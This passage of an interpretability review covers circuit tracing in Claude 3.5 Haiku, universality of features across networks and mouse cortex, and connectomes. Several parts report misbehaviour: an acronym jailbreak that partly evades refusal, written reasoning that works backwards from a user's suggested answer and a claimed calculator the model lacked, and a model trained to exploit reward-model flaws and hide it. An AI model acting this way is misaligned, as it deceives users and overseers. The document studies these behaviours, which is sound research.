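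The Texas features raise the score of "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues liken such arrangements to the feed-forward loops in *E. coli*, but they did not test whether the arrangements occur more often than chance, as Alon's group did for the loops. Such arrangements may be unremarkable in a transformer, where any feature can affect any later layer.

Haiku also took an unwritten intermediate step in response to a medical prompt. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asks which one other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the pregnancy and blood pressure features are the strongest inputs to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never names. Those features then promote its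 other symptoms. Suppressing the preeclampsia features led Haiku to suggest asking about decreased appetite instead, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that it had also represented. This was a textbook case, and the graph for a less clear-cut patient was harder to interpret.

### Two routes to a sum

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two parallel pathways. One combines the rough sizes "about 36" and "about 60" to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

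When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same two pathways as before.

The last-digit feature is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which the model has to predict the year. The year is 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number, so the last digits being added are again 6 and 9. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed Haiku's prediction to 1998, which ends in 8 because 9 + 9 = 18. How the model recognises that it needs to add in a citation remains unexplained.

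Sometimes a sum is only an intermediate result. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer "9", but other features that represent the type of expression help route the 9 into a multiplication, and Haiku correctly answers 27.

### A rhyme before the line

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them, and they contributed to the final word. The researchers had expected the graph to show improvisation, with the model choosing the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

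Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break raised the probability of "habit" as the last word from 19 to 95 per cent. It also changed earlier words. The "rabbit" features had been promoting a comparison beginning with "like", and with them suppressed, Haiku followed "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit". In another experiment, the researchers suppressed both words, switched on features for "green" and let Haiku write the line 500 times. About 73 per cent of the lines ended in "green". Changes of this kind had an effect only at the line break.

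Lindsey and colleagues call this planning because the model represents several possible endings in advance, and changing these representations changes the words that lead up to the ending. When they switched on a chosen word in a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. Their successful examples include a line ending in "hare" after they switched on "rabbit", so this figure may include near misses. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacks the relevant features in the other poems, or Haiku does not always choose its rhymes in advance.

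### One circuit in three languages

Haiku can give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The graphs traced for the three languages share features for smallness, opposites and largeness, while separate features track the prompt's language and select the right word in that language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages.

The researchers changed each part of the task separately. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, made Haiku produce a word meaning "little" or "tiny" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the word for "cold" in each language. Changing the early features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

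To check whether this sharing was widespread, they compared the features active on paragraphs in one language with those active on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

English still has a special role. The shared features for largeness often have stronger direct connections to the English word than to the French or Chinese words, which depend more on language-specific features. The graphs also leave out an important step, because the features for opposites seem to act largely by changing where attention heads attend. Kamath and colleagues later addressed this kind of gap.

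### Declining to answer

When the researchers asked Haiku which sport the fictitious Michael Batkin plays, it replied with an apology for being unable to find a record of him. The graph suggests that Haiku declines to answer by default. Features that respond to the format of a conversation with an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress that group, so Haiku answers "basketball".

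Switching on the known-answer features for Batkin made Haiku name a sport anyway, most often chess. Switching them off for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not stop Haiku from answering "basketball", although according to the graph it should have. Most of the changes also had to be very large. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

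A partial failure of this circuit seems to explain a made-up answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, even though the model evidently could not name one of his papers. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, Haiku declined to answer. Haiku normally says it cannot name papers by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, but when they switched on the known-answer features, it invented a book called "The Batson Principle".

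### Refusing a dangerous request

Haiku also refuses harmful requests, such as one for an advertisement that recommends cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. In the graph, features for this danger activate general "harmful request" features, which lead to the refusal. Suppressing the danger features made Haiku write the advertisement. Suppressing only the harmful-request features made it write a public safety warning instead, since the danger features were still active.

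The general features seem to come from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that the model first learns about many separate kinds of harm and that fine-tuning then connects them.

One way to get around refusals is to hide the word "bomb" in the initials of four harmless words and then ask how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, began to give instructions, and stopped after one sentence. According to the graph, separate pathways supplied the letters, and nothing combined them into a representation of a bomb until Haiku had written the word. Even then, the features for bombs did not combine with the request for instructions. When the researchers switched on a feature for "making a bomb" at that point, Haiku could refuse immediately.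 More general bomb features raised the chance of refusal to only 6 per cent.

The graph also linked the eventual refusal to features for the start of a new sentence. Suppressing these features while holding attention fixed led Haiku to refuse more directly, but when attention was free to change, Haiku continued with the instructions. The features therefore contributed to the refusal mainly through their effect on attention.

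### Written reasoning that does not match the computation

The reasoning a language model writes out before its answer may not match the computation that produced the answer. The researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that a person had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and confirmed the answer. The graph shows that it worked backwards, combining features for the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 to produce 0.8. Suppressing any of these groups of features moved the model away from 0.8.

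The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. When the researchers changed the suggestion to 1, 2 or 3, Haiku wrote 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 to match. With 3, it reached the right answer from a wrong cosine. Without any suggestion, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contains no sign of a real calculation, although the researchers cannot rule out one that their method missed.

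A similar prompt used the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute. In this graph, features for the square root of 64 produce the 8 in 0.8, and Haiku reached the correct answer of 4 whatever the person suggested. The graphs thus let the researchers distinguish two written solutions that both contained the figure 0.8. However, the researchers chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, and the graphs do not explain why the model attends to the suggestion.

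The last case involved a version of Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. Lindsey's team found a feature for the flaws that was active in all 100 of their test conversations, but on only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. They had expected it to be active only where a flaw was relevant.

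One supposed flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training had never directly rewarded the model for writing such verses. Suppressing the group of features related to the flaws reduced the probability of one of these verses from about 48 to 12 per cent. Another supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, which training had rewarded directly. When the model recommended chocolate for soup, most of the influence came through pathways that did not involve these features, so training had apparently also created a separate habit.

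### What the graphs leave out

These examples were chosen from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Each graph covers a single prompt, so the rhyme example is evidence that Haiku sometimes represents an ending in advance, but not that it writes every poem this way. The method had not yet worked on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens.

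Much of the model's computation remains unexplained and appears in the graphs as error nodes. These nodes contributed significantly even in the published graphs, and they dominate when prompts involve obscure subjects or unusual wording. Long chains of reasoning are also hard to trace because the method loses information at every step.

The interventions are better evidence than the graphs alone, but they are only a partly independent test. The researchers hold the altered features at fixed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the agreement with the graph before that point. They therefore give most weight to changes in what Haiku writes. Replacing Texas with California is a strong test because it produced a specific answer that the researchers could predict. Making the original answer disappear by suppressing a group of features is weaker evidence, because many kinds of damage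 could have that effect.

### The same questions in other models

Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on Haiku, because Anthropic has not released its weights. They can look for similar circuits in open models with a software library that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, researchers have used the library to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in the small open models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The Dallas and "small" prompts, which involve the same two topics, were therefore among the first cases to have counterparts in other models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also swapped one concept for another, in 44,596 runs across five domains, including the USA, books and paintings.

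Other work has focused more on testing the method than on individual cases. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to a mechanism researchers already knew. In August 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint post of replications and extensions. Lin (2025) announced the post in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*, along with a public tool that lets users view graphs and alter features.

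Earlier research, which Lindsey and colleagues review, also supported some of the cases. Ferrando and colleagues had found features for known and unknown people and things, and showed that changing these features could cause refusals and made-up answers. Other studies had found two-step recall in some cases but not all, which is consistent with the shortcut in the Dallas graph. The evidence on planning was weaker. One study found no evidence of it in small models and only tentative signs in larger ones.

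Researchers have given different accounts of how language models add. Nikankin and colleagues described a collection of separate rules of thumb, which resembles Haiku's parallel pathways. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them partly by rotation, much like adding hours on a clock face. Both accounts could be right if they describe the same computation at different levels, or if models use several methods at once.

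Applying these tools to a new model does not always test a mechanism. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) used attribution graphs to study how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. The study's main models lacked open weights or compatible transcoders, so the researchers analysed three small open models instead. One of these also had no transcoder, so they traced its responses through a related model. They say their graphs show which concepts recur, not what causes the response.

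### Why call it biology?

Lindsey and colleagues chose the word because a language model's fairly simple training algorithm produces complicated mechanisms, much as evolution, whose basic principles are simple, produces extremely intricate ones in living things. In the joint post, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath conclude that understanding such a model is closer to a natural science than to engineering or computer science. Their conclusion is about how to study models, and it would hold even if the models' circuits were nothing like those in a brain.

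The comparison also explains why the researchers report individual cases at length. They liken their method to a microscope, which revealed cells that nobody had known to look for, and they think the best measure of such a tool is what people discover with it. The rhyme features are their clearest example, since they had set out to find improvisation. Unlike a microscope, however, a transcoder can introduce mechanisms that the model doesn't have.

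The researchers also compare their attribution graphs to the wiring diagrams that neuroscientists make of the brain. A wiring diagram records connections that exist whatever the animal is doing, while an attribution graph shows the influences on a single answer and changes with the prompt. The transcoder's fixed weights would be a closer counterpart to a wiring diagram, but the researchers found them harder to interpret.

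The researchers suggest that features are the building blocks of a model's computation, as cells are of an organism. They caution against taking this comparison too literally because features, unlike cells, are not well defined. The "Texas" step in the Dallas diagram is several features that the researchers grouped by hand, including one that responds to law and government in Texas.

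## Do brains and artificial networks arrive at the same features and circuits?

Most of the circuits described so far come from three networks: InceptionV1, GPT-2 small and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The findings apply to little else unless other networks form similar circuits, a claim known as universality. The strongest version of this claim includes brains.

### Agreement among artificial networks

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four vision models with different designs: AlexNet, VGG19, InceptionV1 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw a few low-level features of this kind form in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, the image collection used to train InceptionV1.

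High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture or blur on the other, appear at about the same depth in four networks. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, they sit between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers of AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. The weights that build them split into one group for high frequencies and one for low in InceptionV1, and also in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50.

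This partly meets Olah and colleagues' standard of matching features and weights over several layers. But it covers only one step of one circuit, and in the other networks the labels on the two groups are based on feature visualisations. All these networks are convolutional image classifiers, and most were trained on the same photographs.

In language models, the algorithm seems to be more stable than the parts that carry it out. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that the circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name also appears in a larger GPT-2 model. The larger model used most of the same circuit to name the colour of an object from a list, and the two tasks shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges and colleagues, 2024) followed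 several circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Heads sometimes stopped doing a job partway through training, but others took it over and the overall algorithm stayed the same. The same kinds of heads also formed at similar points in training in small and large models. These models belong to one family with a common design and common training data, so some similarity is to be expected.

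### Two ways to add on a clock

Very small networks allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can hope to work out the whole algorithm. A favourite task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours and found two different algorithms, both of which could reach perfect accuracy.

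Both first place each number t on a circle, at the point (cos wt, sin wt). Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the number of hours and k is a whole number learned during training. On an ordinary clock, p is 12, k is 1 and w is 30 degrees.

Nanda and colleagues had already found the first algorithm, now called the Clock, in a similar transformer. It adds the two angles with formulas from school trigonometry:

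cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 10 and 3, the points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The formulas give (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. This method has to multiply the two inputs. Attention can do that because an attention head multiplies what it copies by weights that themselves depend on the input.

The Pizza algorithm only averages the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at an angle of 15 degrees, half the angle of the correct answer. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies at 195 degrees, directly opposite. In fact the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 fall on a single line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore has to find out which pair of opposite slices of the pizza the midpoint is in. Doubling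 the angle does this, since twice 15 and twice 195 degrees both come to 30 degrees on the circle. The network can approximate the doubling without any multiplication of inputs, because

|cos θ| − |sin θ| ≈ cos 2θ

and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value.

The two algorithms give a candidate answer c slightly different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

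The extra factor in the second line is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, so the correct answer gets a much lower score for 10 and 3. The factor is zero for two numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of k, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent.

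That network had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. On each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. A transformer with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between these two extremes and found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger. In wider networks, the switch came at stronger attention. Some networks may use a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

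Many of the networks used neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was about a tenth or less among deeper ones. The rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later study.

### One algorithm or several?

Clock addition is an example of a group, which is a set of operations, such as turning a dial or shuffling cards, where doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on seven groups. They concluded that every network used the same method, which turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The Clock is a special case in which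 the matrices are rotations.

A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, called representations. When Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the ways to rearrange five objects, changing only the random seed, the networks differed in which representations they learned. Most ended up with two, but others had more. They generally learned the simplest representation first, but beyond that, simplicity only loosely predicted which ones a network would learn. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish strong universality, in which networks share the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they share general principles but differ somewhat arbitrarily in the details. They found evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

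Other researchers soon questioned the weak kind as well. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and concluded that they used a different algorithm. This algorithm was based on cosets, which are sets of elements that are equivalent in some respect. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1, 4, 7 and 10 form a coset because they all leave the same remainder when divided by 3.

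McCracken and colleagues argue that all these accounts describe variants of one algorithm, which they liken to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. When the number of hours is prime, such as 59, it has no smaller factors to divide by in this way. Instead, neurons that share a frequency k narrow the answer down to numbers that are close together on the circle for that frequency. Numbers close together on one circle are often far apart on another, so a few frequencies together identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that, in an idealised network, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours. They found the same growth in trained networks with ordinary attention, constant attention and no attention.

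In the later paper *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock and Pizza architectures do not learn different algorithms. They group all the neurons that serve the same representation and study the shape that the group's activity traces. They report that, across hundreds of circuits, the shapes from the two architectures are equivalent.

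Part of this dispute is about how finely to describe an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their account to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, which changes the machine code but not the strategy. Any two networks that add correctly are alike if described vaguely enough, so a similarity at that level is uninformative. McCracken and colleagues' account is more specific, because it predicted how many frequencies the networks would learn. But predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured. Researchers face the same choice of level when they compare a network with a brain, where the details are certain to differ.

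### Looking for a model's feature in a mouse

Olah and colleagues' bolder test is to find a feature in an artificial network first and in an animal afterwards. Curve detectors don't qualify because neuroscientists already knew of them from animals. Some neuroscientists had suggested to Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a finding. The researchers studied how much an image can change while a neuron in the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1) keeps responding strongly. Nobody can show an animal enough images to search for the answer directly, so they alternated between the animal and a model of it, a procedure called an inception loop.

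On the first day, researchers showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of V1 neurons with a microscope that detects the calcium signals of active cells. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between prediction and response, corrected for noise, was 0.71. They used the trained networks, called a "digital twin", to design images for individual neurons. On the second day, they showed those images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons again.

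The design began with the single image that the model predicted would excite a neuron most. From there, the researchers looked for 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but were still exciting, by minimising

loss = average of max(0.85 − rᵢ/r_best, 0) − λ × (smallest distance between any two images)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image i and r_best is the predicted response to the best image. The first part penalises any image whose predicted response is below 85 per cent of r_best, and the second rewards variety among the images. As expected, the procedure produced 20 nearly identical striped patches for simulated versions of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, and stripes in shifted positions for simulated versions of their complex cells.

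The real neurons responded to the images designed for them almost as strongly as the model had predicted. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the sets of 20 images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image. Images that differed from the best image in random ways produced only 55 per cent of the response to the designed images, even though they were closer to the best image pixel by pixel. The neurons therefore tolerated particular kinds of change, rather than responding to anything similar to the best image.

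### Receptive fields in two parts

For many neurons, the 20 images had a structure that Ding and colleagues had not seen before. One part of the receptive field held the same pattern in every image. The other part held the same texture, but its position could shift freely from image to image.

To test this description, they showed the mice two kinds of new images built from it. The first kind consisted entirely of random cuttings from a texture designed for the neuron, and produced 31 per cent of the response to the original sets. The second kept the fixed part of the best image and filled only the variable part with cuttings, and produced 86 per cent. Blanking out the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74 per cent, and blanking out the variable part reduced it to 33 per cent, so both parts contribute.

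The researchers mainly chose neurons whose images varied a lot, but a random selection of well-predicted neurons gave similar results. They also ruled out several mundane explanations, including eye movements, signals from neighbouring cells and the long-known opposition between a neuron's centre and surround. The amount of variety in the neurons' images forms a continuous range rather than distinct types, with the simulated simple cells near one end and the simulated complex cells near the other.

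The two parts also tend to differ in spatial frequency. In about three-quarters of 1,200 neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues suspected that such neurons help to find the edges of objects, where texture often changes. They took photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines, replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns, and looked for the crop that would excite each neuron most. For 99.1 per cent of the neurons, that crop contained a boundary between patterns. The patterns differed only in frequency for 39.2 per cent of the neurons, only in orientation for 21.6 per cent, and in both for 38.3 per cent. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single pattern.

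### What the mouse's wiring adds

In Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, tolerant cells combine inputs from less tolerant ones. Ding and colleagues looked for signs of this in MICrONS, a dataset that pairs recordings from more than 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex with an electron-microscope reconstruction of their connections. They used a digital twin of that mouse to estimate how much change each neuron tolerates.

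Their analysis covers 706 connected pairs in the upper layers of V1, in which 19 neurons send signals to 570 others. They compared these with 18,162 pairs in which the sender's output fibre came close to the other cell's input branches without forming a synapse. On a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1, the receiving neuron scored on average 0.16 higher than the sender in connected pairs and 0.14 higher in unconnected ones. Senders with lower scores also made more synapses per millimetre that the two cells ran side by side.

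Both results are in the direction that Hubel and Wiesel's scheme predicts, and they concern cells within one layer of the cortex, where the scheme had little direct support. But the difference between 0.16 and 0.14 is small and only just statistically significant, and both results are based on only 19 senders. The receiving neurons were also no more tolerant on average than the comparison neurons, so the larger step in connected pairs seems to arise because less tolerant cells send more connections.

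### How close is the match?

Ding and colleagues write that the two-part neurons closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks, and suggest that biological and artificial visual systems may both detect boundaries this way. Because they did not start their search from the artificial detectors, they did not steer it towards this result, but they also had not decided beforehand what would count as a match.

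The resemblance is incomplete, because the mouse neurons respond to a much narrower range of patterns than their supposed counterparts in InceptionV1. InceptionV1's detectors respond to texture on both sides, and a wide range of fine and coarse textures will work. In the mouse, one side requires a fixed pattern, and replacing it with patches of random photographs cut the response to 55 per cent. The other side still responds when its preferred texture is shifted, but a texture designed for another neuron worked less well.

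An artificial network also designed the images, so the search could have favoured patterns that such networks represent easily. The second day's recordings address this concern well where the real neurons responded, and a different network architecture produced similar images. However, the recordings cannot reveal images that the model wrongly predicted would excite the neurons only weakly. Ding and colleagues ran the boundary test only in the model, so it lacks even this check against real neurons.

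The MICrONS analysis is good evidence that InceptionV1 and the mouse brain have a similar feature, but it provides no evidence yet for a similar circuit, which is the largest gap in the comparison. Researchers have traced how InceptionV1 builds its detectors. In the mouse, the analysis measured only how tolerance changes from one cell to the next, and nobody has shown which inputs give a neuron its fixed part and its variable part.

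### Damaged language models and stroke patients

Researchers have compared how language fails when brains and language models are damaged. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) uses records of people with aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. The database includes 410 patients, of whom 214 had usable data for naming pictures and 184 for completing sentences. The researchers sorted the patients' mistakes into types, such as words with a related meaning ("goat" for a sheep) and words with a similar sound. They then fitted equations that predict damage in 24 brain regions from a person's mix of mistakes.

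Next, they damaged a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images as well as text, by multiplying some of the weights in one of its 40 layers by random factors, and gave it the same tests. They used the equations to predict a brain lesion from the model's mistakes. They then compared this prediction with the average lesion of the five patients whose mistakes were most like the model's, and with the lesions of patients picked at random. The prediction fit the matched patients better in 67 per cent of 1,987 damaged versions for picture naming and 68.3 per cent of 2,228 for sentence completion, where chance would give about half. The median increase in correlation was small, at 0.07 to 0.08.

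This result is weaker evidence about the model than it appears. The predicted lesion and the matched patients both come from the same list of mistakes, and the equations that link mistakes to lesions come entirely from patients. Anything that made a similar mix of mistakes, including a program that drew them at random in the right proportions, should also score above chance. The comparison also leaves out which layer the researchers damaged. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with another finding. As in patients, mistakes of meaning led to predicted damage along a lower pathway in the brain, and mistakes of sound led to predicted damage along an upper one, but the researchers note that this division may simply come from the human data behind the equations.

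The damaged model made far fewer mistakes of sound than patients do, probably because it works with whole words and pieces of words and never assembles speech sounds. Mistakes of meaning were most common after damage to layers 8 to 20. Fridriksson and colleagues propose a better test, which would start from patients and check whether those with different deficits match damage to different layers. Two of the researchers have ownership interests in companies that hold patents related to the method.

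### Why the same solution might appear twice

A large enough network can solve most tasks in countless ways, so if brains and artificial networks do converge, something must push them towards the same solution. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few shared constraints may be enough. The task rules out some algorithms, and the need to compute with connected neurons rules out others. Two biological facts, that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy, then rule out many of those that remain.

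An example with two neurons shows how these facts can affect what a single neuron responds to. Suppose that the neurons must carry two independent variables, u and v, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron carries one variable, it needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going below zero:

neuron 1 = u + 1

neuron 2 = v + 1

When each neuron carries one variable, the average squared activity, a rough measure of energy, is 1.33 per neuron. The neurons could instead carry the mixtures (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, which contain the same information. But each mixture can fall as low as −1.41, so it needs a higher baseline, which raises the average to 2.33 per neuron. Giving each variable its own neuron therefore uses less energy. If activity could be negative, neither arrangement would need a baseline and both would use the same energy.

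Artificial networks can have constraints similar to the brain's. A ReLU prevents negative activity, and training often penalises large weights, which plays a role similar to the brain's limited energy. Whittington and Dorrell cite studies in which ReLU networks develop more brain-like and more specialised neurons than other networks. The argument is also consistent with the residual stream of a transformer, whose numbers can be negative and need not each have a meaning.

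The argument has limits even in this simple form. Keeping u and v in separate neurons is more efficient when their high values sometimes occur together and their low values do too. If the extremes never coincide, mixing the variables can be more efficient. The example also has as many neurons as variables. InceptionV1 uses ReLUs throughout and still has polysemantic neurons, as one would expect from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

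Constraints can also determine which algorithm a network learns, as the strength of attention did for the Clock and the Pizza. Whittington and Dorrell give an example from memory for sequences. Ordinary recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, learn a solution like one that neuroscientists have found in the prefrontal cortex, while recurrent networks with a separate memory store learn one like that of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. On this view, a model should match a brain region only where the two perform similar tasks with similar machinery. A transformer's attention heads have no obvious counterpart among the constraints Whittington and Dorrell discuss.

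Whittington and Dorrell describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated". Their best examples come from navigation and memory, where researchers can state the task precisely and have a good idea of the algorithm. They note that in vision the algorithm is unknown, and often the task is too. This makes their argument hard to apply to the neurons that Ding and colleagues found in the mouse.

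## What does a full wiring diagram explain, in a fly and in a transformer?

Nobody can yet trace the wiring behind the mouse's two-part neurons as researchers did for InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, and even a complete map of the wiring may not be enough to explain them. A map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them is called a connectome. Neuroscientists have had one for a small worm since 1986 and now have several for the fruit fly. In both animals, the connectome has been a good source of hypotheses but a poor substitute for experiments. Much the same is true of transformers, even though researchers know all their weights.

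### What the two maps contain

To make a connectome, researchers image brain tissue layer by layer with an electron microscope and follow each neuron through the layers. The images show which neurons are connected and by how many synapses. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that a connectome does not give the strength of a connection or its sign (whether it excites or inhibits). Neuroscientists often infer the sign from the chemical the sending neuron releases, and they use the number of synapses as a rough guide to strength.

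| | Transformer | Fly connectome |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | All known | Nearly all synapses visible |
| Sign | Known | Inferred from the chemical released |
| Strength | Known exactly | Estimated from the number of synapses |
| Timing | Fixed order of layers | Differs between neurons; not in the map |
| Influences outside the wiring | None | Neuromodulators; not in the map |
| Links that change from moment to moment | Attention, which researchers can compute exactly | Effects of neuromodulators, which they must measure |
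| Repeating an experiment | On the identical model | Usually on another fly with the same cell types |

The missing connection strengths and the difficulty of repeating experiments are mainly problems of method. In the fly, recognisable cell types recur from one animal to the next, which partly offsets the difficulty of repeating experiments. Artificial networks have no ready-made cell types, so researchers had to discover families such as the curve detectors. These differences make it harder to learn whether a brain and a network share a solution, but they are not evidence that the solutions differ.

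When comparing an artificial network with the fly's early visual system, differences in timing and attention matter more than the network's lack of spikes, because many neurons there don't produce spikes either. A fly's eye supplies only the present image, so its neurons must delay some signals to compare the present with the past. An artificial network can receive many video frames at once and compare them directly. A transformer keeps information from earlier tokens available and uses attention to select from it. Such networks may give the same answers as a brain without using its mechanism, which weakens claims that the two share a solution.

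### A worm with a complete map

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, after years of tracing them through electron microscope images.

Researchers soon used the map to study touch. The worm speeds up when something lightly touches its tail and backs away when something touches its head. They killed chosen neurons with a laser to find which ones these responses require. The sensory neurons for tail touch form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but the response depends on only one of those classes, which receives four of the 31 synapses. Two of those four are electrical junctions, which join the cells directly. For head touch, the essential link consists of two synapses out of 58.

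Counting synapses would not have revealed these pathways. The researchers who studied InceptionV1 mostly followed the largest weights, and doing the same here would have misled them. The comparison isn't exact, because a synapse count is not a weight and a few electrical junctions may have a strong effect. Part of the difficulty is that the map does not give their strength.

A wiring diagram can also be ambiguous. One pair of sensory neurons in the worm responds to a pheromone, a chemical signal from other worms. The neurons' chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while their electrical junctions encourage worms to gather. Which behaviour occurs depends on the circumstances.

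Neuromodulators help determine which circuit is active. These substances, which include serotonin and small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, can spread beyond a synapse and change how neurons respond for seconds, minutes or hours. In the worm, one neuropeptide receptor effectively silences the electrical circuit for gathering but leaves other functions of the same sensory neurons intact. *Beyond the connectome* (2012), a review of well-studied circuits in worms, flies, crustaceans and the retina, concludes that each wiring map contains several circuits, some active and some latent at any given time. *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) likewise describes the connectome as a minimal structure from which neuromodulators build the working circuits.

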